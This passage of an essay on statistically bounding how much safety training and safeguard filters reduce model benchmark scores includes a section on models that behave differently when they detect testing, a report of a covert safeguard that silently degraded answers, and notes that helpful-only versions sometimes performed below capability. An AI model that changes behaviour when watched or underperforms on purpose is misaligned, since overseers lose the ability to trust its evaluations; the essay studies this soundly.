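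The loss also depends on what happens to a flagged request. In Anthropic's apps, Opus answers it automatically. Through the API, Fable returns a refusal with a reason unless the developer has switched on the fallback to Opus. Without the fallback, O is zero and the loss is s × M.

How refusals are scored matters far more on GPQA Diamond than on the broad Vals Index. Anthropic measured 94.1% for Mythos on GPQA Diamond. Compared with that, Vals AI's two scores for Fable suggest that the filters lower the score by about 1 point when Opus answers in Fable's place and by about 39 points when refusals count as failures, although comparing scores from two testers is imprecise. On the Vals Index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable's score by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

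Without access to an unfiltered version, an outsider can only give a range for the capability lost to filters. On SRE Bench, Vals AI recorded help from a stand-in model on 195 of Fable 5.1's 262 tasks. The system solved 28 of the 67 tasks that Fable handled alone (42%) and 32 of the 195 that involved a stand-in (16%). The second rate may be lower because the stand-ins are weaker, because the flagged tasks are harder, or both.

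If the unfiltered model would do at least as well as the stand-ins, the filters lowered this score by 0 to 62 points. The upper end assumes that the unfiltered model would solve all 163 flagged tasks that the system failed. If it would solve 42% of the flagged tasks, the same share that Fable solved of the unflagged ones, the loss is 19 points.

### The part that belongs to training

Subtracting Fable's score from Mythos's gives the cost of the safeguard layer. The total cost of all safeguards would require a model with neither safety training nor filters:

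total = (model with neither − Mythos) + (Mythos − Fable)

On Terminal-Bench, the last bracket is 3.7 points. The bracket before it is how much safety training lowers the score with the filters off. If training doesn't raise the score, that bracket is at least zero, so the total is at least 3.7 points. Mythos scored 88.0%, so training can have lowered the score by at most 12.0 points, and the total is at most 15.7.

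The range of 0 to 12 points lost to training follows from Mythos's unfiltered score alone, and comparing the two products doesn't narrow it. The unfiltered score does help, because an outsider with only Fable's 84.3% would have to allow for a loss of up to 15.7 points. Training may lower the score less with the filters on than with them off, because Opus would answer the rerouted requests whether or not the model had safety training.

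Anthropic ran its Mythos benchmarks without safeguards, but its customers may have a more restricted version. At launch, cybersecurity partners got a model with the cybersecurity filters lifted. A planned program for biologists would lift only the biology and chemistry filters. A customer in either program can measure the capability loss from the filters only in the field where they are lifted.

### Before and after a change in the filters

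Developers sometimes change the filters around a model already on sale, so outsiders can compare the versions before and after the change without special access. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, after the US government imposed export controls, and brought it back on July 1 with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

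Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, tested Fable before and after. On the part of its software test that involves diagnosing faults from a running system's records, the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On the other part, building connections between systems, it fell from 61.33% to 59.33%. On a separate test of office work by agents, the score barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

The steady score on the last test supports the exclusion condition, because that score would probably have changed too if Anthropic had also altered the model or Mercor had changed how it ran its tests. The 19-point fall in diagnosis also occurred where Anthropic expected more false alarms, so the new classifier is the likely cause.

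In August, Anthropic loosened the biology filters, which changed both parts of the loss formula. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rerouting fell by 85% and that requests still flagged now went to the newer Opus 5. If a group of users had been losing 16 points, an 85% cut in s would reduce the loss to 2.4, and a better stand-in model would reduce it further. But this assumes that the gap on the remaining requests is no larger than before. Those requests include virology, toxicology and molecular design, where Fable's advantage may well be greatest. So a professional biologist could have gained little from the change, even though someone asking about a blood test gained a lot.

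### Weakened answers without a notice

All these calculations require knowing which requests the safeguards affected. When Fable 5 launched, one safeguard worsened its answers without telling the user. It applied to requests about building frontier AI models, such as designing the systems used to train them.

The news article *Behold Mythos!* quotes Anthropic's original description of the methods, which included changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (patterns that shift the model's internal activity) and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected the methods to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

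Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic reversed the policy within days and apologized. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic's system card, revised on June 11, now describes a safeguard that passes these requests to an Opus model. Users see a notice when this happens, and the API returns a reason for each refusal.

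Any bound based on counting refusals fails when a safeguard covertly weakens answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions about training infrastructure. The model refuses none and gets 70 right, and the hidden safeguard caused 20 of the 30 wrong answers. If we assumed that safeguards act only through refusals, we would put the loss at zero, when it is 20 points. Without that assumption, the range is 0 to 30 points, which includes the true loss. Although the safeguard affects a small share of traffic, a test on this subject could consist entirely of affected requests.

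This safeguard was part of the layer around the model, so its effect would not count as capability lost to safety training. But an outsider who didn't know about it could easily have blamed training for the 20 wrong answers. Running the same questions on a version known to lack the safeguard would reveal it, because the two versions would score differently on questions that neither refused or rerouted.

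### Versions for approved users

Anthropic has since added a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field access to several Claude models with looser biology safeguards. Participants can run the same test on the public version and their own. Comparing how well approved users and public users do in their ordinary work would be a mistake, because approved users are specialists with harder problems, which badly violates the exclusion condition.

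OpenAI's Astra has an adjustable refusal boundary, which may allow a different kind of comparison. Because that boundary comes from training, comparing a strict setting with a looser one would show some effects of training, which comparing Fable with Mythos can't. But even on its loosest setting, the model has had safety training, so under monotonicity the difference would again be only a lower bound on the full capability loss.

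### When only totals are available

Suppose a developer publishes totals for two versions of a model. The strict version answers 80% of test items and gets 90% of those right. The loose version answers 95% and gets 88% of those right. If refusals count as failures, the strict version scores 72% and the loose one 83.6%, so we can calculate without bounds that the strict safeguards lower the score by 11.6 points.

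It is harder to tell whether the strict safeguards also change the quality of the answers. The loose version has lower accuracy, 88% against 90%, but it also attempts items that the strict version refuses, and those may be harder. A fair comparison would use only the items that both versions answer, and the totals don't show how the loose version did on those.

The economist David Lee solved a problem of this kind in 2009. He wanted to know how a job training program affected wages, but only people with jobs have wages, and the program also affected who had a job. His method compares only people who would be employed with or without the program, and it assumes that the program never causes anyone to be unemployed. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) explains and extends the method. The matching assumption here is that the loose version answers every item the strict version does.

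Take 100 items. The loose version answers 95 of them, gets 83.6 right on average and gets 11.4 wrong. By assumption, 80 of the 95 are also items that the strict version answers. In the best case for the loose version, all its mistakes are among the other 15 items and it gets all 80 shared items right. In the worst case, all 11.4 mistakes are among the shared items, and it gets 68.6 of the 80 right, or 85.75%. The strict version gets 90% of the shared items right, so

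85.75 − 90 ≤ advantage of the loose version ≤ 100 − 90

The loose version's advantage on the shared items is therefore between about −4 and +10 points. Given these totals, the strict safeguards could spoil one answer in ten or slightly improve the answers.

Even rare violations of the assumption about who answers what can make the bounds misleading. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (Okamoto, 2024) gives an example in which only 2.5% of people violate it. The true effect is zero, but the standard bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46, so a researcher would wrongly report a positive effect. Okamoto instead assumes only that most people satisfy it. If the loose version answers at least 95% of the items that the strict one answers, and the strict version does equally well on the exceptions, the range for the two versions in the earlier example widens slightly, to between −5 and +10 points.

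An evaluator can drop the assumption in this case. The two versions answer 80 and 95 of the 100 items, so they must have at least 75 in common. The best and worst cases then give a range of about −11 to +11 points. This works only because both versions answer most of the test. If each answered half of it, they might have no items in common.

Totals for each subject can narrow the range. If both versions answer every history question, the difference in history is exact, and only subjects with refusals need bounds. Semenova also allows the direction to vary between groups, as long as the data show the direction in each one. That would suit a comparison between Anthropic's versions for biologists and for security experts, where neither answers everything the other does because each answers more in its own field.

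An evaluator who can run both versions does not need Lee bounds. They can give both versions the same items, record each result, and compare the scores on the items both answered. Each version should attempt every item several times, because a model may answer an item in one run and refuse it in the next. A developer that has already run both versions could give outsiders the same information by publishing its results for each item.

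## Stand-in baselines and how wrong they can be

All the versions compared so far had been through safety training, so none of them shows what the model would score without it. An evaluator can substitute a score that outsiders can observe, usually that of an open base model, the developer's previous model, a helpful-only version, or the deployed model itself on related questions that it doesn't refuse. Each stand-in differs from the comparison model in some way, and the usefulness of the result depends on how large that difference could be.

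### From a stand-in's score to a range

Call the stand-in's score m, and suppose it is within d of the comparison model's score. The comparison model then scores between m − d and m + d. Subtracting the deployed model's score p gives

m − p − d ≤ capability cost ≤ m − p + d

The cost must also stay between −p and 1 − p, whichever stand-in the evaluator uses. Deriving these limits takes only arithmetic, but justifying d is hard.

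The invented model scores 80%. Suppose a stand-in scores 83%, 3 points higher.

| Largest error allowed (d), in points | Range of the cost, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 3 |
| 2 | 1 to 5 |
| 3 | 0 to 6 |
| 5 | −2 to 8 |
| 10 | −7 to 13 |
| 20 | −17 to 20 |

Once d exceeds 3 points, the range includes both gains and losses, so we can't tell whether safety training hurt the model. In general, this happens when d is larger than the gap between the two scores. Beyond 17 points, the stand-in no longer lowers the top of the range, because the deployed model's score already limits the loss to 20 points.

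Even if the stand-in is off by 5 points, the range is still far narrower than the −80 to 20 that follows from the deployed score alone. If the evaluator also assumes that safety training doesn't raise the average score, the range becomes 0 to 8 points. The refusal-only assumption gave the same range for this model, but an evaluator using the stand-in doesn't have to assume anything about whether safety training lowers the score through refusals or through worse answers.

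Knowing the direction of the error also helps. Suppose the stand-in's score could be up to 5 points too low but at most 1 point too high. The comparison model then scores between 82% and 88%, and the cost is between 2 and 8 points. The cost is now known to be positive, even though the largest possible error is still 5 points.

Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. If each model answers its own random set of 400 questions, the 3-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, so even with a perfect stand-in we couldn't tell whether the true gap is positive or negative. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,300 questions per model. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the margin too.

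### An open base model of similar strength

An open base model lacks all the later training, so it will usually score lower than the comparison model and make safety training seem to reduce capability less than it does, or even increase it.

Part of the shortfall arises because most current tests require answers in a set format. A base model may respond to a question by writing another question, or give the right answer in a form that the grading program can't recognize. Testers can put a few solved examples before the question to show the model what to do. On multiple-choice tests, they can also score the model by the probabilities it assigns to the options instead of by what it writes. These methods work best on short questions. They can't supply skills that later training teaches, such as long reasoning or using software tools, so on a test of long programming tasks the error could be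 tens of points.

A base model "of similar strength" is also hard to find, because the match has to rest on something that safety training doesn't affect, such as the amount of computing used in pretraining, which companies often keep secret. If an evaluator instead chooses an open model because it scores about as well as the deployed model on the test in question, the estimated capability loss will be close to zero whatever the true loss is.

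Another developer's base model was also pretrained differently, perhaps with safety interventions. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models complied with more harmless requests when the interventions began earlier in pretraining. Two equally capable base models could therefore produce assistants that refuse at different rates, even with identical later training.

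The term "base model" can mislead. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant describes tests on "the base model, without system-level safeguards", which refers to the released model with its filters off. That model has had all of its safety training, so it can't serve as a baseline here.

### The developer's previous model

The previous model has been through all of its developer's later training, and outsiders can often still use it. It usually scores lower than the new comparison model, because developers improve their data and methods between releases. This again makes the cost look too small, but in this case an evaluator can turn the bias into a bound.

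Let q be the old model's score. If the new model without safety training would do at least as well as the old one, then

capability cost ≥ q − p

If the old model scored 83% and the new one scores 80%, safety training lowered the new model's score by at least 3 points. The old model's own safety training may have lowered its score too, which would make this bound weaker but still valid.

The bound is informative only when the score falls, and new models usually score higher. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on World-Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model scored 68%, about 9 points more than GPT-5.5 (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). We can conclude only that safety training didn't raise the new model's score by more than about 9 points.

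Scores sometimes fall from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports two tests of laboratory troubleshooting on which the best of the new models scored below GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 84.1% on the first, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0% on the second. In both cases, OpenAI suggests that the test may be saturated and the difference may be noise. Noise is plausible, since the first test has only 60 questions and a margin of error of about 9 points, but saturation is a less obvious explanation for a score of 48%.

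The 84.1% also counts refusals as correct answers, which OpenAI does to avoid underestimating what a model can do. With this scoring, a model that refused every question would get 100%, so GPT-5.5 could have scored higher than Terra just by refusing more. The bound works only if q and p both count refusals as failures.

Whether there is a drop at all can depend on how refusals are scored. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio, where it scored 53.2% and refused 4.9% of the questions. The older GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on the questions it answered but refused about 16%. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's score falls to about 48%, and GPT-5.5 is ahead.

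The old model's score can also vary. OpenAI's card reports that GPT-5.5 scored 59.7% on World-Class Bio, 6.5 points more than the pre-release version scored in April. The model may have changed before release, or the testers may have used different settings.

Anthropic changed its version of a virology test so that newer models could use their thinking settings. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Mythos 5.1 then scored 0.58 on the new version, 0.01 below Mythos 5's new score but 0.02 above its old one. An evaluator who took Mythos 5's old score from an earlier publication as the baseline would see an improvement instead of a small drop.

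The assumption behind the bound can also fail, because a developer may accept a slightly worse result on one kind of task in exchange for gains elsewhere. As a rough check, Anthropic's results on two long virology tasks show that between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the score rose from 0.77 to 0.81 on one and fell from 0.91 to 0.87 on the other. Anthropic used helpful-only versions for at least some of these scores, so refusals probably don't explain the fall. Changes of about 4 points can evidently occur between releases for other reasons, including chance.

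An evaluator who uses an old model as the baseline can allow for how much worse the new model might have been even without safety training. If it might have been up to 2 points worse, a 3-point drop from the old model to the new one implies that safety training lowered the score by at least 1 point. If it might have been up to 4 points worse, the same drop doesn't show that safety training lowered the score at all.

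The old model is also a poor guide to refusals, because its refusal rate could be higher or lower than the comparison model's. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer releases from several developers in a test of harmful responses. The newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more often.

### Helpful-only versions

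Of the four stand-ins, a helpful-only version should come closest to the comparison model, but how close depends on how the developer made it. In their 2025 review of safety reporting, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues point out that companies may train a model for several aims at once, including refusal. In that case, no version from before safety training exists, and the company has to make a helpful-only model specially.

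They also found that companies used unclear names for such models. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version without stating how often it refused. Meta tested models "without guardrails" that still refused requests. OpenAI's o1 system card was the most informative, with separate results for the model before and after safety measures.

According to the more recent card for Mythos 5, Anthropic tested biological and chemical risks using an earlier helpful-only version "with harmlessness safeguards removed". It is unclear from that wording whether Anthropic left out the safety data or trained the refusals away afterwards. Anthropic says in a footnote that it did not directly compare this version's performance with the final model's, but expected their risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. That may be enough for deciding whether a model is dangerous, but an evaluator couldn't use it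 to determine whether d is 1 point or 6.

The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing, or did worse than it could, on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic saw the same in the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, which was again an earlier snapshot. Experts who tested that snapshot found overoptimistic plans and errors of scale, and Anthropic notes that such problems may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the final model.

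A helpful-only version probably scores too low as a stand-in, because it may be an earlier snapshot with less training and may still refuse some test questions. The capability cost calculated from it is therefore probably too small. The error could go the other way if the developer gave the helpful-only version extra training that also improved its skills.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI avoided the problem of different snapshots by giving SecureBio both a representative launch candidate and a "railfree" version of the same checkpoint. The railfree version had no filters and showed no learned refusals. SecureBio tested both with OpenAI's biological filters off, so the filters can't account for differences between them.

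In one of its tests, ReproBAIT, a model tries to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. OpenAI's card reports 85% for the railfree version. The gap is 3 points, as in the invented example, so the sign of the capability cost is uncertain if the stand-in could be off by more than that. It could well be, because the two figures come from separate documents and may reflect different settings.

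For other tests, OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work gives only the best score from any configuration, railfree or not. That is a sensible way to report the most a model can do, but readers can't subtract one version's score from the other's.

Developers mostly test helpful-only versions on dangerous tasks, where refusal is the intended result. On a task that involves evading the screening of DNA orders, the railfree version set a new high score and the launch candidate refused outright. Anthropic found something similar when it asked two versions of Claude Opus 5 to run an influence campaign. The helpful-only version tried but could not run a campaign on its own, while the fully trained model refused. These results show that refusal training works, but they provide almost no evidence about how much it reduces the model's ability to help with harmless tasks, such as making a spreadsheet.

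Comparing a helpful-only version with the deployed model on ordinary tests where neither refuses, such as mathematics, doesn't show whether the helpful-only version is an accurate stand-in. If it scores 2 points higher, the difference could be an error in the stand-in or the capability cost of safety training. Equal scores are also ambiguous, because a stand-in that scores 2 points too low would hide a cost of 2 points.

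Open models allow somewhat better checks, because people can build variants that refuse very little. Bowen and colleagues tested helpful-only versions of Meta's Llama 3 models on WMDP-Chem, a multiple-choice test of chemistry knowledge. These versions refused far less but kept their accuracy, which suggests that removing refusals need not damage a model's knowledge. It doesn't show that the original safety training left that knowledge intact, since removing the refusals might not undo any damage the training did.

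### Harmless questions on the same subject

Bowen and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI had no access to commercial models without safety measures, so they used the deployed models' answers on WMDP-Chem as a stand-in. The test's roughly 400 questions cover knowledge relevant to chemical weapons but are harmless enough that the models almost never refused to answer. o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%.

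They treat these scores as a lower bound on what the models could do without safety measures. This requires monotonicity, which is part of their definitions and means that a model without safety measures should be at least about as capable as the released one on subjects where neither refuses. If safety training had improved a model's performance in chemistry, the score would be too high to serve as a lower bound.

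The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with 50% of them, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with only 10–15%. Together, the two sets of results give a rough idea of how much knowledge the models withheld by refusing.

With four options per question, a model that knows 60–67% of the answers and guesses the rest will get 70–75% right. If o1 could have answered at least 60% of the open-ended requests but complied with at most 15%, its safeguards lowered its score on them by at least 45 percentage points. The true figure could be lower, because recognizing the right answer in a list is easier than producing it, and the 39 requests were not a random sample. The loss also includes any refusals by filters, and the safeguards were meant to prevent these answers.

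The same method could estimate how much refusals lower a model's score on legitimate work. An evaluator would pair each task that draws refusals with a plainer question that needs the same knowledge, and use the score on the plainer questions as m. If those questions are easier than the tasks, m is too high and the evaluator overestimates the loss. If safety training has also damaged the knowledge itself, the deployed model does worse on both sets, so m is too low and the evaluator misses that part of the loss.

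The evaluator must also check that each model answers the plain questions, because a set that works as a stand-in for one model may be useless for another. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on practical laboratory work and leaves out overtly hazardous material. The pre-release GPT-5.5 refused none of them. It also refused no questions in a test of standard laboratory methods, such as detecting proteins in a sample, but Claude Opus 4 refused more than half. On a test about especially dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 refused 0.1% of the questions, GPT-5.4 refused 35% and Opus 4 refused over 90%.

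Knowledge questions are a poor substitute for longer tasks. The version of GPT-5.5 that answered every virology question refused often on most of the nine tasks in a protein design test. In several tasks, it refused but then suggested an "alternative" that satisfied much of the original request, so its score was higher than the share of runs in which it hadn't refused. Scoring every refusal as zero would therefore overestimate the loss from refusals.

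When no harmless version of a question exists, a tester can score refusals first as failures and then as successes. On OpenAI's 60-question troubleshooting test, GPT-5.4 scored 65% with refusals counted as failures and 83.8% with them counted as successes. If safety training lowers the score only by causing refusals, the comparison model's score lies between those two figures, and safety training lowered the score by between 0 and 18.8 points. OpenAI also counted "safe completions", which answer only part of a question, as refusals, so this range includes losses from deliberately incomplete answers.

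### Estimating the error on open models

An evaluator could estimate d from open models for which someone has trained the comparison model. For each such family, the evaluator hides the comparison model's score and predicts it with the chosen stand-in, then reveals the score and records the error. Suppose this gives the following errors for nine families, in points, where a negative number means that the stand-in scored too low:

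−4, −3, −1, −2, +1, −3, 0, −5, −2

The largest error is 5 points, so the evaluator could set d to 5. The errors are also lopsided, ranging from 5 points too low to 1 point too high. Those limits gave the cost of 2 to 8 points for the invented model.

If a stand-in needs adjusting, the evaluator must recalculate the adjustment for each hidden family, using only data from the other families. For example, the adjustment might add the average improvement between releases to the previous model's score. Including the hidden family in that average would make the errors look smaller than they are.

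The reliability of such limits depends on the number of families used to set them. Suppose the deployed model's family is effectively a random draw from the same pool as the nine. Its error is then equally likely to hold any rank among the ten, so the chance that it exceeds 5 points in either direction is 1 in 10. The chance that it falls outside the narrower limits of −5 and +1 is 2 in 10, since it could be either the lowest or the highest. The evaluator would need 19 families to reduce the first chance to 1 in 20.

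Nineteen cases with a known baseline would be hard to find. Developers of open models often publish the base model, but very few people have trained a comparison model by leaving out or replacing only the safety data. Using the published base models as the known baselines would not solve this, because the evaluator would learn how well the stand-in predicts a base model rather than how well it predicts such a comparison model.

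Many open assistants also start from the same few base models. If a base model is weak at mathematics, all the assistants built on it will probably be weak too, and a stand-in may misjudge them all in the same way. The evaluator should therefore hide all the assistants from one base model together. If the nine families came from only three base models, and assistants from the same base model had nearly identical errors, the chance of a larger error would be closer to 1 in 4 than 1 in 10.

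Comparing models with more and less safety training can also mislead when a common cause affects both the amount of safety training and capability. Suppose safety training lowers a model's score by 5 points, but the developers who do the most of it have base models that score 15 points higher. Their models would then score 10 points higher than models with no safety training. Comparing only models that share a base model removes this problem, though the rest of their later training still differs.

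Even a good estimate of the error from open families may not apply to a closed frontier model, because frontier models aren't a random sample of those families. Leading companies do far more reinforcement learning than most open projects that could supply a comparison model. The more a company's later training adds, the further a base model falls below the comparison model, so an error of 5 points in small open models could be 30 points in a frontier model. The error from using a previous model as the baseline depends on how much the developer improved its methods between the two releases, which can't be learned from open families. The error from using a helpful-only version depends on how that version was made, which differs between companies.

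An evaluator can widen d to allow for these differences, but the open families provide no evidence about how much wider it should be. The break-even point doesn't require an estimate of d. For the invented model it is 3 points, so safety training lowered the score unless the stand-in is at least 3 points too high. In the nine open families, the stand-in was never more than 1 point too high. If it is too low for the invented model, the true loss is larger than 3 points. Anyone who claims a loss on this basis would still need a reason to believe that the stand-in doesn't overestimate the closed model's baseline by much more than it did for those families.

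## What an evaluator can honestly report

An evaluator can always turn a range into a single number by adding assumptions, and readers may then see the number without the assumptions. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions and estimates that rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data. He thinks researchers produce them because other scientists reward strong findings and the public rewards simple ones.

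Several of the six types he lists could easily appear in statements about safety training. One type, "dueling certitudes", consists of contradictory claims that rest on different assumptions. The invented model answers 80% of a test correctly, refuses 8% and gets 12% wrong. One evaluator drops the refused questions, which raises the model's score to 87%, and reports that safety training lowered its score by 7 points. Another subtracts a base model's 45% from the 80% and reports that safety training raised the score by 35 points. Both evaluators used the same test results, which support neither figure.

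"Conflating science and advocacy" means choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion. A company that wants to show that safety training does little harm to capability could assume that it lowers scores only through refusals, and report a loss of at most 8 points. A critic could drop that assumption and report a loss of up to 20. "Illogical certitude" comes from a mistake in reasoning, such as concluding that safety training did not reduce capability because the model refused nothing. Training could still have made the model's answers worse.

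Manski also criticizes researchers who switch to a different question because it has an exact answer. He compares them to a drunk who lost his key elsewhere but looks for it under a street lamp because the light is better there. For example, the 3.7-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench directly measures how much filters lower the score. An evaluator can report it as the effect of filters, but not as the effect of safety training.

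### A model report

Suppose the invented model's test has 1,000 short questions about medicines. The report would start with the model's name, the date, the route and the system prompt, then give the measured counts: 800 right answers, 80 refusals and 120 wrong answers. The logs show that filters blocked none of the questions.

The evaluator also sent the model 1,000 harmless prompts, and the judge labeled 40 of the replies as refusals. Allowing for the judge's mistakes, the true refusal rate is between 0 and about 3.5%, so safety training caused refusals on at most about 3.5% of these prompts.

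The next part of the report gives the range for the capability cost. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions from the rows above it and adds one more.

| Assumption added | Range of the cost, in points | Evidence for the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −80 to 20 | None needed |
| Safety training did not raise the average score | 0 to 20 | Fairly good: experiments that added only safety data mostly found losses |
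| It affected the score only through refusals | 0 to 8 | Mixed: plausible for short questions, wrong for long reasoning |
| Refused questions are no easier than attempted ones | 0 to 7.0 | Weak: refused survey questions seemed slightly easier |
| Refused questions are exactly as hard as attempted ones | 7.0 | None |

The evaluator could publish any of these sentences, because each one includes the assumptions it needs:

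- "Without safety training, this model would have scored at most 20 points higher on this test."
- "If safety training did not raise the model's score, it lowered it by between 0 and 20 points."
- "If safety training affected the score only through refusals, it lowered it by between 0 and 8 points."
- "If, in addition, the refused questions were no easier than the others, the loss was at most 7 points."
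- "If the refused questions were exactly as hard as the others, and safety training affected the score only through refusals, the loss was 7 points."

For this test, the range of 0 to 20 makes the best headline because few readers would dispute its assumption. The range of 0 to 8 is also worth giving, since the questions are short. For a test of long programming tasks, the evaluator should report only the first two sentences. To find out cheaply whether the fourth sentence is worth including, the evaluator could ask a few pharmacists to rate the difficulty of the 80 refused questions.

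An evaluator who writes "Safety training lowered this model's score by 7 points" is relying on every assumption in the table without stating any of them. "The drop was probably about 10 points" is no better, because nothing in the data makes the middle of a range more likely than its ends. "We found no evidence that safety training made the model less capable" is true but misleading, because testing only the deployed version can't produce such evidence for any model.

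### Sampling error and the missing comparison

The report also needs a margin of error. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the score of 80% has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) = 0.013, or 1.3 points

The upper end of the range is 100% minus the score, so it has the same standard error as the score. Adding 1.645 standard errors, the usual margin for a one-sided 95% limit, raises it from 20 points to about 22. The lower end is zero by assumption, so it needs no margin.

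With 100,000 questions, the limit would fall to 20.2 points, but no number of questions would bring it below 20. Sampling accounts for 2 of the 22 points, and the missing comparison model accounts for the other 20. The report should give the two parts separately, because readers who see "0 to 22 points, with 95% confidence" may well mistake it for an ordinary margin of error, which has a best estimate in the middle and shrinks as the test gets longer.

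A margin of error can also make an exact figure look far more reliable than it is. The estimated capability loss of 7.0 points has a 95% confidence interval of 5.5 to 8.4, but that interval covers only sampling error. If safety training also spoiled some of the answers that the model attempted, the true loss could be 15 points. A test with 100,000 questions would narrow the interval to 6.8 to 7.1 without correcting the estimate.

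When both ends of a range are estimated from data, the right margin depends on whether the interval should cover the whole range or just the true value, a distinction Molinari makes. To cover the whole range from −80 to 20, the interval has to extend 1.96 standard errors beyond each end, from −82.5 to 22.5.

In 2004, the economists Guido Imbens and Charles Manski showed that an interval meant to cover only the true value can be slightly shorter. The true cost can't be near both ends of a wide range at once, so in practice the interval can miss it on only one side. A margin of 1.645 standard errors is then enough, which gives −82.1 to 22.1. If the range is very narrow, the interval can miss on either side and needs a larger margin. The number of standard errors, c, is the solution of

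Φ(c + w/s) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

Here w is the width of the range, s is the standard error of its ends, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The solution is 1.96 for a range of zero width and almost exactly 1.645 once the range is more than two standard errors wide.

### Models that behave differently when tested

A model may respond to signs that it is being tested, so its score may not describe how it treats ordinary users. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that test results can't settle whether such a model is aligned. Two models can respond identically to everything an evaluator tries, even if one behaves the same way everywhere and the other detects some feature of test prompts and behaves differently without it. No analysis of their test results can tell them apart.

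The proof applies even if the model isn't deceptive and has merely overfitted to test-like prompts, because the evaluator would see the same results. To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using ordinary supervised training. The model complied perfectly when the prompt explicitly signaled an evaluation, but it behaved differently when the signal was only implicit.

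The theorem concerns alignment, but the same reasoning applies to capability. If the invented model's score in ordinary use could differ from its test score by up to 3 points, the range for the capability cost in ordinary use widens from 0–20 to 0–23 points. If that difference has no limit, the test gives no information about the capability cost in ordinary use.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that test results apply only to the conditions of the test, not that testing is useless. An evaluator can make the questions look more like ordinary requests, which should give the model fewer cues that it is being tested, but can't prove that none remain. Santos-Grueiro argues that removing the ambiguity would require information beyond the model's inputs and outputs, such as its internal signals. In practice, most evaluators therefore need to qualify every published result with "on this test".

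### Are the ranges too wide to be useful?

In 1954, William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested calculating the largest error that missing answers could cause in a survey. Manski recounts that Cochran later played the idea down because the errors were too large to be useful. A customer comparing two models might object to bounds on capability loss for the same reason. If the customer knows only that safety training lowered one model's score by 0 to 20 points and the other's by 0 to 15, they can't tell which lost more.

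Someone who prefers exact figures could argue that "7 points, assuming that only refusals matter and refused questions are equally hard" tells readers more than "0 to 20 points". Readers who doubt the assumptions can adjust the figure, provided the evaluator shows them how. Molinari describes a related approach called sensitivity analysis, which starts from an exact estimate and then relaxes the more doubtful assumptions. For the invented model, let q be the share of refused questions that the comparison model would get right. Let h be the net loss on attempted questions, in points. Then

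capability cost = 8 × q + h

The estimate of 7.0 comes from setting q to 0.87 and h to zero. A reader who thinks q is between 0.5 and 1 and h is between 0 and 3 gets an estimate of 4 to 11 points.

Manski argues for ranges because weak assumptions give people with different beliefs something they can agree on. Two readers of the model report could agree that the loss is at most 20 points on this test and find that they disagree only about whether safety training made attempted answers less accurate. Researchers can investigate that question on open models. If the readers had seen only the figures 7 and −35, they might not have found the source of their disagreement.

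Reporting an exact figure alongside the range does little harm, and sensitivity analysis makes the figure useful. But it shouldn't appear alone, because a news story may well repeat the 7 points and leave out the assumptions. Manski calls this "media overreach", another of his six types of incredible certitude.

### Making a decision with a range

Suppose a developer offers to build a new version of the invented model for a hospital. It would be just as safe, but would recover all the capability lost to safety training. The hospital must commit before the developer builds the new version, so it can't test it first.

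If the price is worth 25 points of accuracy to the hospital, it should decline, because it can't recover more than 20. The range is wide, but it is enough for that decision. If the price is worth 5 points, the hospital needs to know only whether safety training lowered accuracy by more than 5. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, makes the same point about doctors, who often need to know only whether the probability of illness is above a certain threshold to choose between monitoring and treating a patient.

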